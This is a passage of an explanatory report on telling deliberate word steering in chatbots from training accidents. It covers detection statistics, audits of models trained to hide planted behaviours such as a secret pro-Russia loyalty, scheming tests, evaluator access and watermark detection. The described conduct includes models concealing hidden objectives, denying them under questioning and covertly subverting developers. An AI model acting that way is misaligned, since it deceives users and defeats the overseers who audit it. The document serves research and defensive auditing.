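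The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Transfer was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with all the weights trained, so LoRA is not necessary. The system prompt also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13% when there was no system prompt.

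A preference for "traffic fee" might therefore pass between two products built on the same base model even if developers deleted every mention of the charge from the training data. This is speculative, because the experiments mostly concerned favourite animals and none tested a contested term. Ordinary text seems to carry hidden preferences between unrelated models more readily than numbers do.

When models learn from another model's output, one operator's deliberate word choice could also spread to other companies' chatbots without those companies knowing. Several systems would then shift their use of the same word without any coordination, even though someone intended the original shift.

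### Comparing the overlap with what shared causes predict

To judge whether two chatbots agree suspiciously often, the analyst has to estimate how many of the same words would have become more common in both anyway. Let *a*ⱼ be the probability that term *j* becomes more common in chatbot A through causes that also affect other chatbots, and *b*ⱼ the same probability for chatbot B. If nothing else links the two, the expected number of terms that rise in both is

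Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ

Suppose an analyst tracks 1,000 terms from local politics through the latest updates of two rival chatbots. In each chatbot, 50 terms become more common, and 16 of those terms are the same in both. If every term had the same 0.05 probability of rising in each chatbot, the expected overlap would be 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 2.5 terms. An overlap of 16 or more would occur by chance less than once in 100 million cases.

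But suppose both companies had added the same archive of council documents to their training data, and 100 of the terms were official expressions common in it.

| Terms | Number tracked | Rose in A | Rose in B | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official expressions | 100 | 40 | 40 | 16.0 |
| All others | 900 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 16.1 |

Among the official expressions, each probability is 0.4, so the expected overlap is 100 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 16. The common source would produce exactly the observed overlap.

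An analyst who defined the group of official expressions after seeing which terms overlapped could explain away any result. It is safer to estimate the probabilities from earlier updates, or from chatbots that nobody suspects. But if those chatbots were also coordinating, the baseline would include the effect the analyst is looking for.

The total can also hide a suspicious pattern. Suppose the two chatbots share 20 terms, 16 of them official expressions and four from the other 900. The total typically varies by about 2.4 either way, so 20 is unremarkable. But based on the archive, we would expect almost no overlap among the other 900 terms, and four matches there would occur by chance only about twice in a million cases. Those four terms are worth examining, particularly if "traffic fee" is one of them and the others also favour the council's side.

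Timing can help explain why several chatbots make the same shift. New training data affects a chatbot only when its company releases a new version, and companies release versions on different schedules. If five chatbots switched to "traffic fee" in the same week and none had a new version, shared training data would be a poor explanation. They might still have found the same new council page through web search, so the analyst should repeat the test with search turned off.

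A shared style could make several chatbots prefer formal words, but it would not obviously make them favour the council's vocabulary in one dispute after another. The baseline matters here too. All 20 chatbots in the earlier audit used language closer to the Democrats', so further agreement in that direction would not be surprising.

A shift that appears in several systems under the same unusual conditions would be stronger evidence of coordination. If two chatbots shifted toward "traffic fee" only for users in the city and only in the month before a vote, they would be unlikely to have learned this separately from the same web pages. Both companies might still be following a public rule about election information, which the analyst could look up.

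Operators could also coordinate without causing the same terms to rise. If one promoted "traffic fee" while another avoided "traffic tax", a comparison of rising terms would miss the connection.

### A human campaign in the US Congress

Political parties also coordinate their wording, and some of their instructions have become public. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) covers speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016 and counts 508,352 different two-word phrases, used 287 million times in total.

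Their measure of partisanship is how well an observer could infer a speaker's party from a single phrase. If phrase *j* makes up a share *r*ⱼ of Republican speech and *d*ⱼ of Democratic speech, an observer with no other information should believe the speaker is a Republican with probability

*g*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ / (*r*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ)

Partisanship is the average probability that the observer assigns to the correct party:

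π = ½ Σ [*r*ⱼ*g*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ(1 − *g*ⱼ)]

A value of 0.5 means that phrases reveal nothing about party, and 1 means that they reveal it completely.

Estimating π from the observed frequencies badly overstates it when the vocabulary is large, because a phrase that occurs only once must come from one party or the other and so looks perfectly partisan. Suppose the two parties are equally likely to use any given phrase, but a fifth of each party's speech consists of phrases that occur only once. Even if all other phrases are evenly split, the estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, when the true value is 0.5.

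Gentzkow and colleagues measured this bias by assigning parties to speakers at random, which makes the true value 0.5. The naive estimate stayed far above 0.5 and varied over time much as the estimate for the real parties did. Without correction for this bias, speech would have appeared no more partisan in recent years than in the past.

One of their corrections calculates *g*ⱼ for each speaker from all the other speakers, so a phrase that someone happened to use can't count as a clue to their own party. Their preferred method adjusts for differences such as the speaker's state and gender, and uses a penalty to shrink each phrase's party difference towards zero unless the data clearly support it. Both methods gave values close to 0.5 when parties were assigned at random.

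The same check would work for chatbots. An analyst who compares six suspected chatbots with six others can split the twelve into two groups of six in every possible way and count how often the difference in vocabulary is at least as large as the one between the original groups.

With the bias corrected, partisanship was low and fairly steady for more than a century, then rose sharply. An observer who heard a one-minute speech could identify the speaker's party with a probability of 54% in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009. Most of the increase came from the parties using different phrases for the same topic, such as "tax relief" and "tax breaks", and a small share of phrases accounted for much of the increase.

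The rise began around the 1994 election, when Republicans led by Newt Gingrich won the House of Representatives with a platform called the Contract with America. Their consultant Frank Luntz tested language on focus groups, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. A memo to Republican candidates that year was titled "Language: A Key Mechanism of Control". A few years earlier, House Republicans had formed a "Theme Team" to "develop ideas and phrases to be used by all Republicans".

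Phrases from the Contract became much more frequent in the Congress of 1995–1996, which is unsurprising because members were debating its proposals. The phrases also became more partisan and continued to do so after their frequency fell, which is harder to explain by the agenda alone.

Gentzkow and colleagues think new methods of persuasion are a likely cause but say they cannot be certain. Live television coverage began in the House in 1979 and in the Senate in 1986, which is too early to explain the break by itself, but it may have made well-chosen phrases more valuable. The word counts show when the change happened and which phrases were part of it, but the evidence that it was planned comes from the memos and the people involved.

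### Coordinated accounts on social media

Researchers who look for coordinated social media accounts rarely have such documents, so they look for accounts that behave more alike than expected by chance. *TeleTwin* (2026), which tests detection methods on a simulation of Telegram, describes a common approach. Analysts link accounts that share the same content or hashtags, or that post at nearly the same time, and then look for groups with many such links.

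If 40 accounts post the same 20-word sentence about the "traffic fee" within two minutes, they almost certainly did not write it independently, because there are many other ways to word it. That doesn't establish deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that coordinated patterns can arise without manipulation. For example, members of a residents' group might openly share a message for everyone to post.

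Whoever runs the 40 accounts can use a language model to word each account's message differently, and can spread the posts over several days. This removes the identical sentences and the burst of activity. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) therefore describes simple checks for repetition as obsolete. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts also adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

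Analysts can compare the meaning of posts instead of their exact words, but this creates false alarms. If 40 residents separately ask the same chatbot to help them complain about the charge, their posts may be very similar even though the residents did not coordinate. Analysts would need to know how similar such posts usually are, just as Schaeffer and colleagues needed a baseline for answers to the same request.

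These signals are even less useful for a chatbot's own answers. A chatbot normally words each answer afresh, and the timing of its answers depends on when users ask. An audit could still find the effect of an instruction to promote "traffic fee", because the term has to appear unchanged in the answers for the instruction to work. But two chatbots are far more likely to choose the same one of two common names by chance than to produce the same 20-word sentence, so a match on one term is much weaker evidence of a shared author.

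## Can deliberate steering be told from an accident of training?

An outsider who suspects a chatbot's operator of promoting the term "traffic fee" usually has only the chatbot's answers to examine, and nothing like the Republicans' memos. Those answers can be evidence of a plan only if an accident of training would probably have produced different ones.

### The identification problem

Let *D* be all the text that an analyst has collected from the chatbot. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a plan against an accident, given that text, are

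P(plan | *D*) / P(accident | *D*) = [P(plan) / P(accident)] × [P(*D* | plan) / P(*D* | accident)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before anyone looked at the text. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text would be under each explanation. Suppose a plan and an accident would both lead the chatbot to say "fee" in 90% of its answers and to write identically in every other respect. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for any text the chatbot could produce, so the odds don't change however many answers the analyst collects.

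More answers do give a more precise picture of the chatbot's behaviour. With unlimited testing, the analyst would learn how often it uses each term for every kind of user, question and date. If θ stands for this complete pattern, the most that output can ever contribute is the ratio

P(θ | plan) / P(θ | accident)

A general preference for "fee" could easily come from either cause, so its ratio is probably close to 1. A preference that appears only for the city's residents, and only in the month before a vote, is less likely to arise by accident, so its ratio should be higher. But the chatbot's answers don't show how often accidents produce such a pattern. Estimating that requires cases with known causes, and there are only a handful.

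An operator who understands the problem can choose a pattern that training accidents commonly produce. For example, the operator could tell the chatbot to prefer official terms on every subject, and it would then use "traffic fee" along with hundreds of harmless expressions.

An operator can also take advantage of a real accident. Suppose training happens to leave the chatbot with a preference for "fee". An employee notices, and the managers decide to keep it because they support the scheme. The preference is deliberate from then on, although the answers haven't changed. Only a record of the decision, or someone who was there, could reveal it.

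### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

Favoured words that all help the same side are an obvious sign of a plan, but training can produce the same pattern by accident. Suppose an audit covers 20 local disputes in which the council and its critics use different names, and the chatbot prefers the council's name in 17. If each choice were an independent coin toss, the council's name would win 17 or more times in about 0.1% of such audits. But a chatbot that had learned from the council's archive would choose the council's name almost everywhere, and its 20 choices would not be independent because they would share a single cause.

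The analyst can look for disputes in which the two explanations predict different wording. If the suspected beneficiary is the company that collects the charge, the council's official term may sometimes be bad for the company. A chatbot that has merely absorbed the archive should still use the official term in those cases. The analyst also has to name the beneficiary before looking at the results, because almost any list of words will suit somebody.

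Effects that appear only for certain topics or users can also look suspicious, since an operator trying to influence a vote has little reason to target people who live elsewhere. But a chatbot that searches the web will find more local pages for local users, and it may remember words a user chose in earlier conversations. Training can also concentrate an effect by accident, as it did when a reward that nobody meant to favour goblins concentrated them in one personality. Repeating the test with search and memory turned off would remove the first two explanations.

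A third pattern is substitution, in which "fee" rises while "tax" falls. Known training artefacts have mostly looked different. In the study by Galpin and colleagues, for example, "underscore" rose together with most of its synonyms. Substitution therefore suggests that something influenced the choice between the two names. That could be a court ruling that the charge is legally a fee, or a general rule about wording, like Anthropic's instruction that Claude should prefer neutral terms. Such a rule is deliberate, but whoever wrote it may not have known about the traffic charge.

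Timing is weak evidence when updates are frequent. A company that updates its chatbot every month will always have an update in the month before a vote. News coverage and the company's election rules may also change in the same weeks. A shift that begins within hours of a system prompt edit is more informative, because it points to the edit as the cause. It still doesn't show that the editor intended the shift, since one edit can change many behaviors at once.

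Finally, the preference may return after the company has corrected it. An operator determined to promote the term could quietly restore it once complaints died down, but a return can also be accidental. OpenAI's goblins came back because the next model's training had begun before anyone found the cause. To judge why a preference returned, the analyst needs to know when the new version's training started, and usually only the company knows that.

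### Combining the signs

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 shifts in chatbots' wording is deliberate, and that a certain sign appears in 80% of deliberate cases and 5% of accidental ones. Among a million shifts, 1,000 are deliberate and 999,000 accidental. The sign appears in 800 of the deliberate shifts and 49,950 of the accidental ones, so the probability that a shift with the sign is deliberate is

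800 / (800 + 49,950) ≈ 1.6%

The sign is 16 times as common in deliberate shifts as in accidental ones, but nearly all the shifts that show it are accidental because accidents are so much more numerous. If a second sign has the same rates and is independent of the first within each group, both signs appear in 640 deliberate shifts and about 2,498 accidental ones, so the probability that a shift showing both is deliberate rises to about 20%.

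The result depends heavily on the prior, which is the assumed share of deliberate shifts.

| Share of shifts that are deliberate | Probability after one sign | Probability after two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. The prior can't be estimated from the known cases, because they are mostly the conspicuous ones. The share of deliberate shifts also depends on what counts as a shift. Nearly all shifts will be harmless if the analyst counts every word that becomes more common after an update, but the share of deliberate ones may be much higher if the analyst counts only contested political terms. The 80% and 5% are just as uncertain, since estimating them would require many cases with known causes.

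The signs are also rarely independent. A chatbot trained on the council's archive will favour the council's side and also replace "tax" with "fee". Suppose half of the accidental shifts with the first sign also have the second, instead of 5%. The second sign is then only 1.6 times as likely in a deliberate case as in an accidental one (80% against 50%), and the probability of deliberate steering after both signs is 2.5%, not 20%.

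If the analyst checks for both signs and finds only one, the missing sign lowers the probability of deliberate steering from 1.6% to about 0.3%, because 95% of accidental shifts lack that sign but only 20% of deliberate ones do. An analyst who tests for five signs and reports only the two that appeared will therefore overstate the evidence for deliberate steering.

### Evidence beyond word counts

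Some kinds of evidence have far larger likelihood ratios. Suppose investigators would find an internal message proposing "traffic fee" as a way to win the vote in 30% of deliberate cases, but in only 1 in 100,000 accidental ones. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, finding such a message would raise the probability of a plan to about 97%. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against a plan, because investigators would find none in 70% of deliberate cases.

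Most other records help locate the cause before anyone asks about motives. Archived versions of a model show which update introduced the preference. Checkpoints, the copies developers save during training, can narrow the change down to a stage of training, but outsiders have seldom had them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

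A staged release can serve as an experiment. Suppose a company gives an update to a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and volunteers in both groups ask the same neutral questions. If the chatbot says "fee" in 88% of answers with the update and 52% without it, the update caused the 36-point difference. If the company introduces a new model and a new system prompt in separate stages, the analyst can also tell which one caused it. But companies often give updates to paying customers first, and those customers may ask different questions or live in different places.

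An instruction to use the word in a published system prompt would show that somebody chose it. The absence of such an instruction is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because xAI's public record had gaps and Anthropic made Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge without any instruction. An auditor inside the company could compare the published prompt with the one the chatbot received.

An auditor can also directly test the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. The auditor writes pairs of answers that differ only in whether they use "fee" or "tax", then compares their scores. If "fee" consistently scores higher, the auditor has probably found the cause, as OpenAI did with its goblins, and then needs to find out why. The raters may just have liked answers that sounded official, or they may have been following written guidelines to reward the term.

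Training data can contain clearer traces. If 3,000 newspaper articles in the data use "traffic fee" where the published originals have "traffic tax", a person or a program made the substitution. The edit history may show who wrote the program and whether it was meant to standardise terms across the whole collection. To learn more about the motive, investigators need messages, meeting notes and interviews, because someone could make the same edit to tidy an archive or to help a political campaign.

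### How well do audits find hidden behaviour?

Researchers test auditing methods by deliberately giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it, and contrasts this with another exercise, in which auditors who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

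Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the process. They built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to admit it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. A second language model, the investigator, questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

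With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the model under audit continued as plain text instead of answering in a chat. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than the best tool, but they helped in some cases. For example, in the model versions that were easiest to audit, the investigator found hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a tool that picks out recognisable concepts inside the model.

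Success rates depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. For this second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real auditor wouldn't know which kind of model they were examining.

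The behaviour directed at Anthropic staff resembles steering aimed at one city's residents, because an auditor who never claims to belong to the group sees nothing unusual. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed it. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, again on models with weaker concealment training. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed.

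Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that output tests largely missed a planted loyalty, especially when auditors didn't know whom it served, but that inspecting the training data exposed it.

These success rates probably overstate what an auditor could achieve with "traffic fee". The investigator in *AuditBench* knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow, explicitly trained behaviours may be easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely. The benchmark measures how often an investigator finds a behaviour. Because every behaviour in it was planted deliberately, measuring how often an investigator correctly identifies the cause would require a separate test that also includes accidental habits.

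### What outside auditors are allowed to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the second level, auditors use more non-public information and examine the company more broadly. Depending on the level, auditors might need access to the model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

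Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. An auditor would need something close to that level to conclude that nobody planned a shift, because an operator with a secret plan has a reason to withhold the evidence. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to a model, including its source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model directly when the information it has requested proves insufficient, or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Companies that refuse access face fines. A newspaper or university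 that suspected steering couldn't use these powers, because they belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. The powers also exist to check compliance with the Act and investigate systemic risks, and it is doubtful whether one city's vocabulary would qualify.

US federal agencies have some leverage as customers. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires them to include terms on unbiased AI in new contracts for language models. Lawfare reports that agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and may in some cases request system prompts and bias evaluations. Under the guidance, agencies should not demand model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). An agency could therefore learn of an instruction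 to say "traffic fee" if it requested the right prompt, but it would be less likely to find a preference that came from training.

Companies have gone further voluntarily. In September 2026, several leading developers signed a White House accord, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off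 limits. The limit on customer data would matter in a steering case, because evaluators would need real conversations to learn what the chatbot told residents before the vote.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November 2026, is more restrictive and gives each of four organisations different terms. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning text, selected internal tests and many records of past training runs, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and can examine relevant training data and records of changes to training.

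Evidence about people's intentions is harder to get. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

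Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an employee told Apollo that managers had ordered the use of "traffic fee", the published report might therefore refer to this only indirectly. Detecting political vocabulary is not the stated purpose of any of these arrangements.

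### An operator's plan or a model's own aim

Wording that no operator planned could still serve an aim of the model's own, so evidence against an operator's plan is not necessarily evidence of an accident in the ordinary sense. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "scheming" for AI models that covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.

To test whether the chatbot uses "fee" out of habit or to help the scheme succeed, an auditor could tell it that residents support the scheme more when they hear "traffic tax", because a tax sounds more accountable. A chatbot with a habit should keep using "fee", but one that has the goal of making the scheme succeed should switch to "tax", because its choice would depend on the consequences. The case for a goal would be stronger if the chatbot also left out the best arguments against the scheme, and if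 it did these things only when it appeared to treat the conversation as unmonitored.

The switch alone would not show whose goal it was. A chatbot whose operator had instructed it to win support by whatever wording works best would pass the same test. Running the model without its system prompt rules out such an instruction, but somebody could still have trained the goal into it. The Russian loyalty in *AuditBench* was planted, and a model that had arrived at the same loyalty by itself could give identical answers. This is the same identification problem as before, and the auditor again needs training records to resolve it.

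The claims that Apollo plans to test at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, suggest what those records should cover. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Before attributing the preference for "fee" to the model itself, an auditor would want to find the goal-directed behaviour described above and no request for that preference in the training data, rewards or instructions. A reward that unintentionally favoured support for the scheme would still fit this explanation, because an unintended goal must have some source.

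The model's reasoning text could also help. If a chatbot repeatedly writes, unprompted, "calling it a fee will help the yes side" before it answers, that is better evidence of deliberate steering than an explanation it gives when an auditor asks. Confessions are unreliable, especially under pressure. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models internally to make them more honest, the models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour.

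## How small, slow or scattered a shift would escape detection?

Nobody examines training records or interviews employees until someone notices that a word's use has changed. Some changes are too small to distinguish from chance. Others build up so gradually that the expected frequency rises with them, or are spread over so many words that no single word changes much in frequency. An analyst can estimate these limits of detection before collecting any text, and use them to judge how much confidence a finding of "no change" deserves.

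### How much text a small rise requires

Suppose a word that occurs once per 10,000 words becomes 10% more frequent, and an analyst has *n* words of text from before the change and *n* from after it. If the word's frequencies in the two periods are *p*₁ and *p*₂, its counts differ by *n*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) on average. If occurrences are independent, that difference has a standard deviation of about √(*n*(*p*₁ + *p*₂)).

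In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. The analyst also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the rise is real. For that, the average difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations above the cut-off. Setting *n*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) equal to 2.80 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

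With *p*₁ at 0.0001 and *p*₂ at 0.00011, *n* is about 16 million words in each sample.

This calculation assumes the analyst chose the word in advance. For a search through 20,000 words, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.0000025 and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 4.71, so *n* becomes about 65 million. Overdispersion increases *n* further. If the word occurs in clusters of four, the variance of the counts and the amount of text required are both four times as large.

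| Rise in frequency | One word named in advance | 20,000 words tested | 20,000 words tested, clusters of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 million | 3 million | 12 million |
| 20% | 4 million | 17 million | 68 million |
| 10% | 16 million | 65 million | 260 million |
| 5% | 64 million | 250 million | 1 billion |
| 2% | 400 million | 1.6 billion | 6.2 billion |

Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as much text, and detecting the same rise in a word half as common takes twice as much. In the city's local press, which publishes 500,000 words a month and uses "traffic fee" 80 times per million words, detecting a 10% rise would take about 41 months of articles on each side of the change, even without clustering. If an analyst compared one month with another, the rise would have to be about 73% for an 80% chance of detection. A report of "no significant change" should therefore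 state the smallest rise that the test could reliably have found.

More text reduces sampling error, but not the real variation in usage. If a word's frequency normally varies by 5% from year to year, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 7%. A 10% rise is then only 1.4 standard deviations, however large the corpus is.

### Slow shifts

Monitoring also takes longer to detect smaller shifts, because the CUSUM method adds up monthly excesses until their total reaches an alarm threshold. The delays below come from a standard approximation. They assume monthly noise with a standard deviation of 5 per million and an allowance of half the shift, which is the best setting if the analyst knows the shift's size.

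| Lasting rise, per million words | Average delay with one false alarm per 1,000 months | Average delay with one false alarm per 20,000 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2.5 | 31 months | 55 months |
| 1.25 | 83 months | 174 months |

An analyst who tracks 20,000 words would need the stricter setting to limit false alarms to about one a month. A rise of 1.25 per million would then take an average of more than 14 years to detect.

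These delays assume that the expected level stays fixed. Many monitoring systems keep updating it, for example with the average of the previous 12 months, so that ordinary language change doesn't set off alarms. Suppose "traffic fee" starts at 80 per million and rises by 0.5 every month. The 12-month average lags the current rate by six and a half months of growth, or 3.25 per million. If the allowance is 5, this gap is always too small to count, and the sum stays at zero apart from noise. After five years the term has reached 110 per million without an alarm. With a baseline fixed at 80 and an alarm threshold of 30, the alarm would come in month 21.

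A fixed baseline has the opposite fault of raising false alarms, because after enough years many words will have drifted away from it for harmless reasons. Analysts can use both, comparing each year with the updated baseline to catch sudden changes and with a distant fixed period to catch slow ones. A projected trend line can also hide a slow shift if the shift began during the years used to fit the line, because the projection then includes its continued growth.

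### Shifts spread over many words

Suppose 100 words, each occurring once per 10,000 words, all become 2% more frequent. To detect the change in any one of them, an analyst would need 400 million words in each sample. Together they make up 1% of all text, so about 4 million words per sample are enough to detect the change in their combined count. But the analyst must know which words to count, because there are far too many possible groups of 100 words to try them all.

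Text watermarking uses this advantage. A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that the model's operator can recognise with a secret key. It is a deliberate lexical bias but not lexical steering, because its only purpose is to mark text.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed an influential watermarking scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens. This makes the model more likely to choose a green token when several tokens would fit, but has almost no effect when only one fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

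To test a passage, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, *g*, among the *T* tokens in the passage. If the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

A passage of 200 tokens written without the watermark should contain about 100 green tokens if γ is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A threshold of *z* = 4 requires at least 129. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermarked passages contained 159.5 on average, which gives a *z* of 8.4, and 98.4% of them were detected. Most of those missed were passages where the model had little choice of words, such as memorised text.

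In theory, the *z* test would wrongly flag unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the test's false positive rate is higher than its nominal rate. Repetition can also distort the result, because a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

The test needs only 200 tokens because the key identifies which words are favored at each position, so every choice contributes evidence. Ordinary word counts would reveal much less, because a word's overall frequency changes little when it is green after some tokens and red after others.

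A two-word term can be an exception. When the lists depend only on the previous token, "fee" always has the same colour after "traffic". If a model is equally likely to write "fee" or "tax" there, and the key makes "fee" green and "tax" red, the watermark strength used in that test would make it write "fee" 88% of the time. With γ at 0.5, about a quarter of keys would have this effect, and an audit would find a strong preference that nobody had chosen. Schemes that use several preceding tokens largely avoid the problem, because the colours change with the earlier words.

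### Watermarks in use

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini products with SynthID-Text since 2024, according to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday's *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude models released after 2 August 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI-generated content took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when two words are about equally likely, such as "overcast" and "grey", a key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead of a random number. The watermark doesn't consistently favour either word. It is weak in short or factual passages, which offer fewer such choices.

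Outsiders can't check most of this. For example, Nemecek and colleagues point out that an operator could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by seeing which key matched. Anthropic denies that its watermark identifies users, but no outside test could show whether it does.

A key holder can also measure AI use across a population without reliably identifying individual texts. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, propose assigning one colour to a whole response. The program accepts every green response but sometimes rejects a red one and generates another. In the simplest case, half of unmarked texts are green, compared with about 73% of marked texts at one of their privacy settings. If 57% of a large collection is green, the estimated share of marked texts is (57 − 50) / (73 − 50), or about 30%. A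 single green text is only weak evidence that the text is marked, since unmarked texts are often green too.

In a harder test with only 100 essays and a weaker privacy setting, the typical error was about 11 percentage points. If chatbots used such a watermark, a key holder could estimate how much of the local press came from a model. That would help separate pasted uses of "traffic fee" from changes in people's own vocabulary.

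### Testing without the key

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, developed tests that need only a model's answers. To detect watermarks that use green and red lists, they ask the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3" with a random word from a list of four fruits, varying the verb and the digit. The watermark's effect depends on the last few tokens before the fruit, so it should change with the digit but not with the verb. If a model avoids one fruit after a run of 3s whatever the verb, but not after a run of 7s, that suggests a watermark.

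They designed two other tests for different kinds of watermark. One looks for too little variety when a model answers the same prompt many times. The other checks whether a model's choices change when it has recently produced the same sequence, since some schemes switch the watermark off for repeats. In experiments on open models, each test typically gave a significant result only when the matching kind of watermark was present, at an estimated cost of less than $3. None of the tests gave a significant result on GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The tests have no guaranteed statistical power, so these results don't rule out watermarks in those models.

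Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried the green-and-red test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and found no watermark in ten configurations. His experiments on an open model show one way the test could miss a watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have occurred before. If the program also counts the prompt as earlier text, copying digits from the prompt switches the watermark off at the tokens the test checks, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

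He then redesigned the test so that Claude had to write out a 40-digit number that the prompt showed with spaces between the digits. The share of Fable's answers containing its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. For two related models that Anthropic had not yet listed as watermarked, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules he had set beforehand.

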